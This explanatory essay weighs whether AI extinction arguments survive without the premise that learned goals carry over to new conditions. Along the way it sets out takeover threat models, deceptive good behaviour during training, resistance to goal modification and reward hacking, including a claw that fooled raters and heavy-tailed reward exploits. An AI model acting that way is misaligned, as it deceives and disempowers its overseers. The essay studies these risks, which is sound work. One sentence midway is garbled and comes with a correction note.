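# Do AI risk arguments that avoid goal extrapolation still support the extinction conclusion?

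## The classic argument and the routes that drop its premise about goals

Arguments for existential risk from artificial intelligence claim that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. The best known, called the classic argument, does not require anyone to mean harm. Developers build a system that ends up pursuing a goal they did not intend, and it achieves that goal because it is more capable than they are.

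The classic argument for extinction requires a machine to keep pursuing its goal in conditions very different from those in its training. Critics who regard neural networks as curve-fitting devices doubt that it would. Some defenders now argue for disaster without this premise, which critics describe as changing the reasons while keeping the conclusion. It is disputed whether these newer arguments also support the conclusion of extinction.

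### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. People can build a machine that far exceeds them at nearly every kind of thinking, and such a machine could gain enough of a lead to dictate what happens to the world.
2. Intelligence and final goals vary independently (the orthogonality thesis). A brilliant machine could care about nothing except making paperclips.
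3. Human values are hard to specify and crude goals are easy, so the machine's final goal will probably differ from what its makers meant.
4. Almost any final goal gives a machine reason to keep running, to protect that goal from alteration and to gather resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. A machine that understands its position will cooperate while it is weak, so good behaviour in testing proves little.
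6. By default, then, the machine takes control and uses up what people need in order to live.

In the classic argument, extinction comes at the end, as a side effect. Between its third and fourth steps, the argument also assumes goal extrapolation, meaning the competent pursuit of a learned goal in situations unlike those of training. This assumption is easy to miss. Bostrom's machine has a final goal in roughly the way a chess program has a scoring rule, and it applies the same goal in the laboratory and after taking over the world.

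### The version for deep learning

Developers do not write goals into a neural network. They adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and whatever goals it has are a by-product. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, rebuilt the argument on that footing. They imagine a future network with human-level ability or better across most intellectual work. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of data, then fine-tune it with rewards based on human ratings of what it does. Their chain has six links:

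1. The rewards are imperfect, and a network that understands its own training will exploit the flaws that supervisors are unlikely to notice.
2. Training produces networks that plan. They represent possible outcomes, predict which actions lead to which, and consistently choose actions that lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Those outcomes are the network's goals.
3. The goals stay in force far outside the fine-tuning situations, over longer periods, at larger scales and through new strategies. This is goal extrapolation.
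4. Some of the goals conflict with what people want, because mistakes in the rewards, the reward mechanism itself or accidental correlations can all go along with high scores.
5. Such goals make power useful. They also make good behaviour in training useful, since it wins the supervisors' trust and protects the goals from modification.
6. After deployment the systems gain power at humanity's expense and become an existential threat.

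Like the critics, Ngo and colleagues recognise that the argument depends on new conditions. They say in an endnote that a significant part of their analysis assumes "distribution shifts", meaning changes between the situations in which a network is trained and those in which it is used. They also distinguish two ways a network can fail after such a change: it may become incompetent, or it may competently pursue the wrong thing. The classic argument needs the second kind of failure. Their example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent in a toy environment for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which were now useless.

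The third link may need less extrapolation than it seems to. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect that broad goals would most likely arise through generalisation beyond the fine-tuning data. They add that this need not mean going beyond the pretraining data, which for a language model includes a large share of everything people have written. Both versions also allow that developers might fine-tune systems directly on long and ambitious work, such as running an organisation or doing new science, in which case a broad goal would lie inside the training distribution from the start.

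### Interpolation and extrapolation

A training distribution is the range of situations in a system's training and how often each occurs. A fitted curve illustrates what it means to be inside or outside that range.

Suppose someone hangs loads of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 newtons from a spring and finds that it stretches 2 centimetres per newton. The line y = 2x passes through all ten points. Reading off the stretch at 5.5 newtons is interpolation, because that load lies between measured ones. Reading it off at 12 newtons is extrapolation. Now take a second curve:

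y = 2x + 0.000001 × (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) … (x − 10)

At each of the ten loads one of the brackets is zero, so this curve also passes through every point. The two curves stay within half a millimetre of each other between 1 and 10 newtons, but they are 40 centimetres apart at 12 newtons.

The ten measurements don't determine which curve is right at 12 newtons. *Alignment as function fitting*, a forum essay that also uses a spring, explains that the missing information comes from physics. An engineer trusts the straight line because of Hooke's law, and only while the spring remains elastic. Interpolation also needs an assumption, since the values can dip unexpectedly between two known points, but it is usually safer. For data with many dimensions, *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2024), uses the standard geometrical test. A new point counts as interpolation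 if it is a weighted average of known points, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data.

In the analogy with AI, loads stand for situations and the curve stands for behaviour. The straight line is the goal the developers meant, and the second curve is a different goal that produces the same behaviour throughout training. An opinion writer in *Scientific American* rests a whole case on this, arguing that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of safety tests. This proves less than it seems to, because infinitely many curves also fit the spring measurements, and engineers still make usable predictions. The risk depends on which of the possible goals training tends to produce, and theory gives little help with that. One participant in the discussion of *Deep learning is function approximation* pointed out that without an account of which functions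 are "simple" for the training process, statistics gives no basis for predictions about new cases, reassuring or otherwise.

### The interpolation objection

According to the classic argument, trouble outside the range will look like the second curve, which is smooth and exact but far from what anyone wanted. People who raise the interpolation objection expect junk there instead.

François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* states the underlying view. It describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to a big dataset, and compares it to a database that can blend its entries. Such models are "limited to using interpolative programs they memorize at training time" and cannot write new ones when a situation calls for it. They generalise only locally, to inputs close to their training data. An image classifier that never saw sofas in training labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard.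 A network learning to land a rocket on the Moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people work out the physics and succeed within a few.

Getting from there to safety takes one more inference. The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* starts from a remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a part of a network which never does anything in training cannot be intelligent. It then makes a stronger conjecture, that a system too far from its training to be aligned is also too far from its training to act intelligently. If so, the third link of the argument fails, because a network in unfamiliar conditions may crash or produce nonsense but will not run a campaign against humanity. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, interviewed in *Raphael Milliere on generalization and scaling maximalism*, sets existential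 risk aside on broadly similar grounds, the limits of deep learning in understanding and generalisation.

One reply in the same thread as the conjecture seems to me-free reading of the matter the strongest.

[Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled and should be deleted. The text continues from here.]

A reply in the same thread accepts Christiano's remark but rejects the conjecture. Any machinery that works must have been active during training, but nothing guarantees that it will still aim at the same target elsewhere. The key-collecting agent, for example, kept its skill after the change but was no longer useful. Another participant added that the abstractions that keep a system aligned could fail sooner than the ones its abilities depend on.

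Experiments support a modest form of the objection. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two mid-sized language models trained on two-step reasoning problems solved every problem of that kind but failed almost completely on problems with other numbers of steps. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) had a language model write scripts to generate measurements from an unusual diode circuit, then compared the output with measurements from a real one. The generated readings fit the textbook relation between voltage, current and resistance almost perfectly, without the scatter of real instruments, even when the model was given a full description of the procedure. But any script that calculates one of these quantities from the others will produce that fit, regardless of what the model that wrote it understands, and neither experiment tested whether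 a goal persists in a new setting. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) also think that models rely on patterns from their training data, but in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* they expressly exclude from their claim systems with tools and agents, which are the subject of the classic argument.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the data, so successful networks extrapolate all the time. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test examples do fall inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, where the network has re-encoded its input. Bonnasse-Gahot also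 found that closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. How unfamiliar an input is to a network is therefore a matter of degree, measured in the network's own representation of its inputs.

When Anthropic's model Claude wrote a C compiler in Rust, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, called the result interpolation because the training data contained many existing compilers. He may be right, but if interpolation includes writing compilers, it may also include many dangerous things. *The Extrapolation Problem* bluntly states the objection that more data only widens the zone in which a network performs well, but a wide enough zone could still include dangerous abilities. The objection has already failed as a claim about the limits of AI ability, because AI systems now solve research problems whose answers were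 not in any training text. There is still a narrower doubt about whether coherent goals, as opposed to skills, carry over beyond the training data.

### Three routes without the premise

The substitutes accept that doubt, at least for the sake of argument, and look for danger inside the familiar range.

Goodhart failure occurs when people optimise a stand-in for an intended result so hard that they lose the result. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that researchers trained to grasp a ball by rewarding it for human approval. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and it did this on the same task it was being trained to do.

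Misuse is harm that people cause by directing an AI that does what they ask. The AI needs no goals of its own, and the better it follows instructions, the more useful it is to them.

Imitation-based risk comes from what a model learns by predicting human text or copying other agents. Human writing contains many schemers and tyrants, so a model does not have to invent a dangerous character. A model that can predict what such characters would say may also be able to plan as they would.

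### Where a route can end

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ greatly in how much they leave behind. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The definition depends mainly on whether humanity can recover. A worldwide collapse that allows recovery is only a global catastrophe in the terms of the reference entry *Existential catastrophe*, however many people die.

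| Endpoint | What is left | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans | Yes |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Humans, but never again a civilisation | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans without real influence over civilisation's course, for good | Yes, if losing that influence destroys humanity's potential |
| Recoverable catastrophe | Global damage, after which people rebuild and regain control | No |
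| Conventional harm | Deaths or losses that existing institutions can absorb | No |

Permanent disempowerment is hard to classify. Ord's dystopia is a world with little or no value, which might not describe a comfortable humanity under machines it cannot overrule. But that humanity would have lost the power to choose its future, which is enough to count the outcome under the broader definition. It is still not extinction, and versions of the classic argument differ on whether they get that far. Bostrom concludes that humans die. Ngo and colleagues describe assistants that gradually come to control large organisations, and systems that design new weapons to extort or attack people. They conclude that humans lose control, and it takes a further step to get from there to extinction.

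### What would preserve the case

A new route could be a serious danger and still leave the old conclusion unsupported. To stand in for the classic argument, it has to pass four tests:

1. Same endpoint. The route reaches extinction, or at least another existential catastrophe. A route that stops at disempowerment supports the broader claim and leaves extinction unargued.
2. Comparable probability. The route is about as likely to reach that endpoint as the classic argument made it seem. A bare possibility is too little, since almost any powerful technology offers one.
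3. Failure by default, without a human villain. Ordinary developers with ordinary motives get the disaster unless they do something special to prevent it. Misuse fails this test by definition, which does not make it a smaller danger.
4. No second chance. The first serious failure also removes the ability to correct it.

Familiar conditions matter most for the last test, because developers can usually, though not always, find and fix a fault that appears during training. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent that learned during training to chop down trees, and felled all of them before it could learn to leave some standing so that the forest would grow back.

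## The charge that the reasons changed while the conclusion stayed

By 2019 some people working on AI risk had noticed that their colleagues were still worried but no longer gave Bostrom's reasons. Critics often conflate two complaints about this change. The logical complaint is that the newer reasons may not support a conclusion as strong as the old one. The complaint about motive is that people who keep a belief after giving up their reasons for it may never have held it for those reasons.

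### The sudden jump

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) develops the logical complaint. On his reading, Bostrom's argument combines three features: the danger comes from the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what its makers want), AI becomes superintelligent in a sudden jump without a long period of gradual progress, and the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

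Much of the argument depends on the jump. Without it, no single system is likely to get far enough ahead of the others to take control alone. Developers can learn by trial and error on weaker versions. And a machine is less likely to turn on people unexpectedly after a long period of good behaviour, because clumsier machines would have tried it earlier and been caught.

Paul Christiano and another researcher, Katja Grace, dropped the jump and kept the alignment problem. Other writers dropped both. Adamczewski's comparison comes out like this:

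| Argument | Does the danger come from misalignment? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Where does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | Probably in existential catastrophe |
| Christiano and Grace | Yes | No | Human values slowly lose their influence, which may or may not count as existential |
| Misuse | No | No | Rarely in anything existential |
| War between great powers | No | No | Rarely in anything existential |
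| Competition that erodes values | No | No | Rarely in anything existential |

So the premise missing in 2019 was the jump, while goal extrapolation remained. But the jump was a main reason to think humanity gets no second chance, so anyone who gives it up needs another reason to think that.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, wasn't satisfied with the obvious objection to a gradual story, that people would fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. Shah argued that misalignment may be easy to see but hard to fix, and that people have a reason to keep running a system that is "aligned enough" for its current abilities, because it remains useful. Even so, Shah expected humanity to cope, mostly out of a general faith that it deals with its problems, and had no idea how likely the risks unrelated to alignment were. Shah's main motive for working on AI safety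 was that AI will have a very large impact, so it is worth some effort to make that impact good. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show that human extinction is likely.

Another commenter suspected that many people had always thought a jump unlikely but worth preparing for. If so, they weren't being inconsistent, but their view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome, because a risk can be worth preparing for even when it is unlikely.

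Dropping a premise can also strengthen an argument, if the premise has become unnecessary. In a related discussion, one participant made roughly this point about recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI would redesign itself into something far more capable. Early writers needed this idea to explain how a machine that people could build would lead to one that could take over the world. Then ordinary research succeeded at one ability after another, and it became easier to imagine people building the dangerous machine directly, so the participant thought little had changed except the emphasis. This is a good point about how a machine becomes powerful, but it doesn't explain why developers couldn't learn from its weaker predecessors.

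### Six arguments for one priority

After a conference where the participants had strikingly varied reasons for caring about AI safety, Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted at least six. Richard Ngo, who later led the deep-learning restatement of the classic argument, thought a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest:

1. Maximisers. This is essentially Bostrom's argument, with a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal as hard as it can.
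2. Target loading. Even with the right goal in hand, nobody knows how to make an AI that actually tries to achieve it. A neural network may extrapolate from its rewards in ways that no human would.
3. Prosaic alignment. AI systems built by familiar methods come to dominate the economy. Competition punishes anyone who slows down, and people eventually lose the ability to correct the systems' values.
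4. Human safety. No person or institution would stay trustworthy with absolute power over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carries out human wishes is not enough.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities. People use AI to invent terrible weapons, entrench a dictatorship or hack vital infrastructure, or they hand it enormous projects and a bug ruins them.
6. Large impacts. In the weak form, AI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is worth trying to steer. In the strong form, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the most intelligent one will control the future.

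Ngo mentions extrapolation from training only under target loading, and human extinction only under misuse, supposing that people might be irrational or malicious enough to use weapons that would wipe out humanity. All six arguments share the conclusion that AI safety deserves priority. That conclusion is much weaker than the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, and much easier to keep when the reasons for it change.

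Ngo was nevertheless uneasy about the list. Several good arguments for a claim normally make it more probable, but weak arguments are easy to make. If a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, Ngo wrote, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", especially when the belief matters socially, though Ngo called this weak evidence.

In a note later added to the essay, Ngo treated maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the strong form of large impacts as facets of a single "second species" argument, and no longer regarded human safety as an AI safety problem. Some of the apparent variety had therefore come from how Ngo divided the arguments. But the merged argument is about losing control of the future, which does not necessarily mean extinction, since chimpanzees lost control of their future to a more intelligent species long ago and still exist.

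Ngo also relayed a comparison from Beth Barnes, another safety researcher. In the 1930s, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, members of an anti-nuclear movement might have disagreed about whether to fear deliberate use, accidental detonation, a chain reaction far larger than planned, or political instability. The movement would still have been right to worry.

The comparison shows that having a mixture of reasons doesn't prove confusion, but a prediction may need a new argument when one of its reasons fails. The fear that led most directly to extinction was of a runaway chain reaction that, in its extreme form, would consume the whole planet, and it was groundless. A campaigner who gave up that fear but kept predicting the end of all life, now because of accidental launches, would have needed a new argument. Something like one appeared decades later, when scientists calculated that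 smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter. New reasons for an old fear can be good ones, but they have to justify all of it without help from the reason that failed.

### How much a change of reasons should lower confidence

The year before, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had named this pattern "justification drift". In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), he told an audience of effective altruists, whose movement funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, that they should treat it as a warning sign if their interest in AI stayed constant while their reasons for it changed. He also described how this could happen without dishonesty. AI is fun to talk about, and an interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Sceptical AI researchers seldom took the time to write detailed criticism, and people who try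 to influence the far future don't get prompt feedback on their progress.

Wei Dai, who had been in these debates since the early days, thought the accusation was unfair to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other founder of the field. Dai said many of the supposedly new arguments had been there from the start, though nobody had written all of them up clearly. Yudkowsky had proposed early on that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which already accounted for the worry that humans themselves aren't safe. Early writers had also wanted a single dominant AI partly because they feared the results of competition among many AIs.

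Ngo apologised for any suggestion that the charge was personal and restated it as a claim about the field. Ngo saw more concern about target loading, less about recursive self-improvement, more people expecting gradual progress, and serious criticism of the idea that an intelligent machine must be a maximiser. There were three possible explanations, which could all be partly true: newcomers drawn in by the old arguments had rejected them and thought of others, the original proponents had changed their minds, or readers had misunderstood the proponents and only the emphasis had changed. Ngo counted the first two as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

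Dai replied that the reasons would change somewhat in any field, even one whose subject really was important, so the changes should count only if there were more of them than expected. Ngo disagreed that the expected amount was a special threshold. Ngo had underestimated how many changes there were, and on finding out had downgraded the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai then realized that they had been talking about different people, and agreed.

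Both are right, because a change of reasons should lower confidence only to the extent that such a change is more likely in a field that is wrong than in one that is right, and sound fields revise their arguments too. Someone who already knew the history has no reason to lower their confidence, but someone whose confidence depended on believing that Bostrom's case had survived a decade of scrutiny has reason to lower it considerably.

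The complaint about motive is harder to dismiss if new evidence can't explain why the reasons changed. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread from 2020, Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could explain it. Many of the arguments for gradual progress that had recently swayed people could have appeared ten years earlier, and some had. Machine learning had also largely displaced hand-written AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out. Either the field had been too confident before, or the newer views were wrong. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," he wrote, though he wasn't sure what.

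Dai objected there that contributors to the forum LessWrong had noticed many of the problems years earlier. Garfinkel agreed, and mentioned Grace and the economist Robin Hanson as early critics. This makes the history look worse in one respect, because good criticism had been available but changed few minds.

Another participant in the thread remembered it differently, saying that the competing views were already visible in 2016 and most individuals had kept theirs, but younger people had since joined who tended to side with Christiano. The participant attributed this to their training in machine learning. Shah replied that neither Shah nor Christiano had started with that training, and that both had moved to machine learning because they disagreed with the older approach. If the participant's account is right, few people swapped one reason for another to save a belief. A selection effect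 is still a concern, because people who found the classic argument unconvincing had little reason to join the field and look for a better one.

### Old arguments with gaps, new ones in outline

Garfinkel objected that the classic argument imagines someone giving a goal to a machine that is already brilliant. In machine learning the order is more or less reversed, since developers supply feedback first and the ability grows under it. He also objected that the argument relies on human preferences being too subtle to specify. Nobody can specify a face or how to fly a helicopter either, yet machines have learned both. He didn't think arguments about war or instability could easily replace the classic one, because a mid-sized war might have no lasting effect by the standards of someone concerned with the very long run.

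Garfinkel expanded on this in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He compared the classic argument to a published proof in which a reader finds one doubtful assumption and a few missing steps. The theorem may well be true, and somebody may repair the proof, but the theorem isn't established yet.

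He had a different complaint about the newer arguments, which were the proposed repairs. Many came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and he wouldn't have been comfortable asking people to give millions of dollars or change careers because of them. He had more sympathy for these arguments than for the thoroughly worked-out ones, which he disagreed with, but they were sketches. Christiano had described one way for things to go wrong, Hanson had criticised it, and Christiano had answered, but the exchange more or less stopped there.

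Garfinkel estimated that his probability of an existential accident with AI had fallen roughly tenfold. He had become more concerned about other routes to catastrophe, but not enough to offset the drop. His remaining worry about accidents rested on the very general thought that AI has known safety problems, future systems will be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power. He still recommended the field to people whose talents suited it.

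The complaint about sketches is out of date, because Ngo, Chan and Mindermann have since given the case the full-length treatment he asked for. But their version still relies on goal extrapolation, so it strengthens the old argument without supporting the arguments that avoid that premise.

### The charge since 2025

Critics renewed the charge when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

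The sharpest version of this charge is in Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book. Collier recalls that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and thought its values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect alien values because developers now grow AI through a training process they don't understand. Collier complains that the technology has been replaced, yet they reach "the exact same conclusions they always have". If the danger lies in superintelligence as such, a chapter on how companies train today's networks is irrelevant. If training does matter, so does the fact that the networks learn from human writing, which might make their values less alien.

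In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI denies that the reason changed. Harms remembers the original argument as a claim that nobody knew how to write the right values into a machine, or how to write a procedure that would find them. That claim applies equally well to hand-written programs and trained networks, but it is so general that it is hard to say what development in AI would count against it.

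The founders of Mechanize, an AI company, make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then declared their theory compatible with both. They conclude that either the two are reinterpreting their old claims or those claims were always vague enough to fit anything. The founders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, since critics say their work will destroy the world, but the question they raise is fair. Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares both of changing their reasons and of never changing them. Both accusations can be true if the general argument stayed the same while the evidence offered for it changed.

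A narrower dispute shows how hard it is to settle who said what. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett had earlier asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should think alignment easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 followed instructions and kept to moral limits fairly well. Barnett added that they had never expected AI to misunderstand human values. Their defenders say that understanding was never the difficulty, because a machine can know exactly what people want and not care. That distinction appears in Bostrom's book, so they didn't invent it to explain GPT-4 away. It also partly answers Garfinkel's point about faces and helicopters, because a machine can learn to recognise what people want without learning to want it.

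In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger gives an argument more specific to deep learning. He argues that training for success produces a mind with many drives that balance only under training conditions. Current models show signs of this, and companies patch the symptoms without finding the causes, so a safeguard might fail when a user switches to Portuguese. This is a new reason for the old conclusion, and evidence could count against it, for instance if safeguards began to hold up reliably in conditions nobody had trained for.

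Most of these critics accept that the danger is serious but dispute that extinction is nearly certain. Collier worries about superintelligence and, in reply to Harms, says she would accept a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls the attempt to build superintelligence "ludicrously dangerous" but finds that the book proves less than it claims. The review says the book barely defends two premises it needs: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The philosopher William MacAskill, answering Bensinger, puts the risk of AI takeover between 1 and 10 per cent and asks how anyone can be so sure that all present safety work will be insufficient.

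Commentators also disagree about whether the argument still depends on a sudden jump. Harms says the book doesn't need one, and that its takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until humanity has lost. Collier concedes that her review put the point too strongly, but maintains that the story still needs a radical break between the AI that wins and everything before it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who likewise finds a sharp but unstated threshold in the book.

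Some of the doubts about a sudden takeoff have weakened. Bensinger reports that Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise the gradual view, gave a sudden takeoff a 30 per cent chance in 2018. The dispute is mostly about beliefs that evidence can't test, but in 2022 Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might move him to 50 per cent, and he then lost the bet.

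However, Bensinger's defence of the threshold doesn't depend on speed. If a general receives one new soldier a day, his army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed. Tests of his loyalty before that day don't reliably show what he will do after it. The threshold therefore explains why people can't simply learn from their mistakes, which is one of the things the sudden jump used to explain.

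But the example of the general explains why the first serious failure would be the last only if he has ambitions that stay hidden or inactive until his situation changes, and then pursues them competently. In an AI, this pattern would be goal extrapolation. Giving up the jump therefore made the argument depend more on the premise disputed in the interpolation objection. Defenders who now give up that premise too have lost two explanations of why the first serious failure would be the last.

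Some writers are content to rely on other arguments. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a longer list than Ngo's, with counterarguments. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. He acknowledges that the point isn't new, and thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk as well. His argument doesn't require a jump or a machine with goals of its own, and if there were no second chance, the reason would be the effects of the technologies.

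## Optimising a flawed measure under familiar conditions

Of the three routes, Goodhart failure most resembles the classic argument, since nobody has to intend harm. It also has the most mathematical support. But most of the theorems establish something well short of catastrophe, and the ones that go further require either an extremely powerful optimiser or unfamiliar conditions.

### When error wastes effort and when it does harm

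Suppose a company wants good answers from a chatbot. Call the true quality of an answer V. The company can't observe V directly, so it uses a score U, such as a rating from a hurried reader, and the difference between the two is the error X:

U = V + X

Choosing answers with a high U favours those with a high V, but also those with a high X. The result depends on how large the errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

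Let V and X be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the company generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its quality will average about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the company had chosen by true quality. The error reduces the gain, but the chosen answer is still far better than a typical one, and generating more answers would improve it further.

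Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its quality. There is a 63 per cent chance that the batch contains at least one such answer. If it does, the highest-scoring answer will be little better than a random pick, but no worse.

Optimising the measure does make things worse if its flaw favours something bad. If it overrates only answers that endorse the user's mistakes, the company will end up choosing answers of below-average quality, and this becomes more likely as the company generates more answers to choose from.

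Selection can cause this kind of harm only if the measure's error depends on quality. An answer of quality v passes a threshold t only if its error is at least t − v, so the error needed to pass falls as quality rises. If error is independent of quality, better answers therefore pass at least as often as worse ones. The average quality of the answers that pass may then be no higher than the average of all answers, but it can't be lower.

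*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) takes its names for these outcomes from earlier mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. Goodhart's law is benign while harder optimisation still helps, weak when the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero, and strong when it turns negative. In the worst version of the strong case, the expected true value falls without limit. Which case applies seems to depend mainly on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, although the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

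### Measures that leave something out

Error and quality become linked when a measure omits something people value and the things it includes compete with the omitted one for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this. A robot acts on a world with L attributes, and people want more of each. The robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Past a certain point, physical limits mean that more of one attribute requires less of another.

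Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still trade some of a missing attribute for more of one in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

The final state might still be an improvement overall, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot will end up at or below that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective and every method of optimising it.

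Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement can at first raise the total to as much as 20, when all four stand at 5. It then continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are 0, for a total of 14.1. The users are worse off than at the start, but only slightly, because under this constraint the omitted attributes stop falling at zero.

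If human survival is an omitted attribute, and its lowest value is no survivors, the first theorem implies extinction. This is the closest the mathematics of Goodhart failure comes to supporting the extinction conclusion. But the theorem assumes that the robot eventually reaches the physically possible state that scores best on its objective. A recommendation system can't do that, and a machine that can has already won the contest for power that the classic argument is meant to predict. The model also has no training distribution. The robot applies one fixed goal everywhere, as Bostrom's machine does, so the model implicitly assumes goal extrapolation.

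In the same model, a robot whose objective lists the attributes people currently care about most raises true welfare near the present state of the world, as long as it doesn't waste resources. People can therefore keep raising welfare by revising the objective as they go, provided that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. A flawed measure leads to permanent loss only if one of these two conditions fails, and the flaw alone gives no reason to expect either to fail.

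### Heavy-tailed error

Developers seldom let a language model optimise a score without restraint. They begin with a base model trained to predict text, train a second model to predict how people would rate its answers, and then adjust the first model to earn high predicted ratings. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. If Q(x) is the base model's probability of an output x, and P(x) is the adjusted model's, the divergence is

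D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs and is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The developers hope that the predicted ratings will remain accurate if the model stays close to its starting point.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this hope can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In that case, for any average score and any limit on divergence, however small, some model reaches the score while staying within the limit.

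An adjusted model can achieve a much higher average score while staying close to the base model by making enormous scores slightly more common. Suppose that under the base model the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which gives an average of 1.5. An adjusted model could score above a million once in 10,000 outputs and otherwise behave as before. Its average would rise by at least 100, but its divergence from the base model would be only about 0.003 nats.

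Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to describe a model whose score rises very high while its true value stays at about the level of the base model. An example could be an assistant that gives its usual answers 9,999 times and then produces one piece of nonsense with an extremely high score. The developers have wasted their money, but their model is about as good as the one they started with, so the result isn't a disaster in the ordinary sense.

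By contrast, if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters, and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for odd strings of text that would score unusually well. A model that produced the best of these one time in a hundred would diverge by about 13 nats, but its average score would hardly rise. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They point out that training might not find the bad models whose existence they proved, and that capping the reward prevents the problem.

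In the reassuring half of the result, true value stays near its starting level only if it is light-tailed too, so that no rare output matters enormously. That assumption is fair for a chatbot's answers but poor for a system that could kill a great many people, because a small rise in the chance of a vast loss can outweigh everything else the system does.

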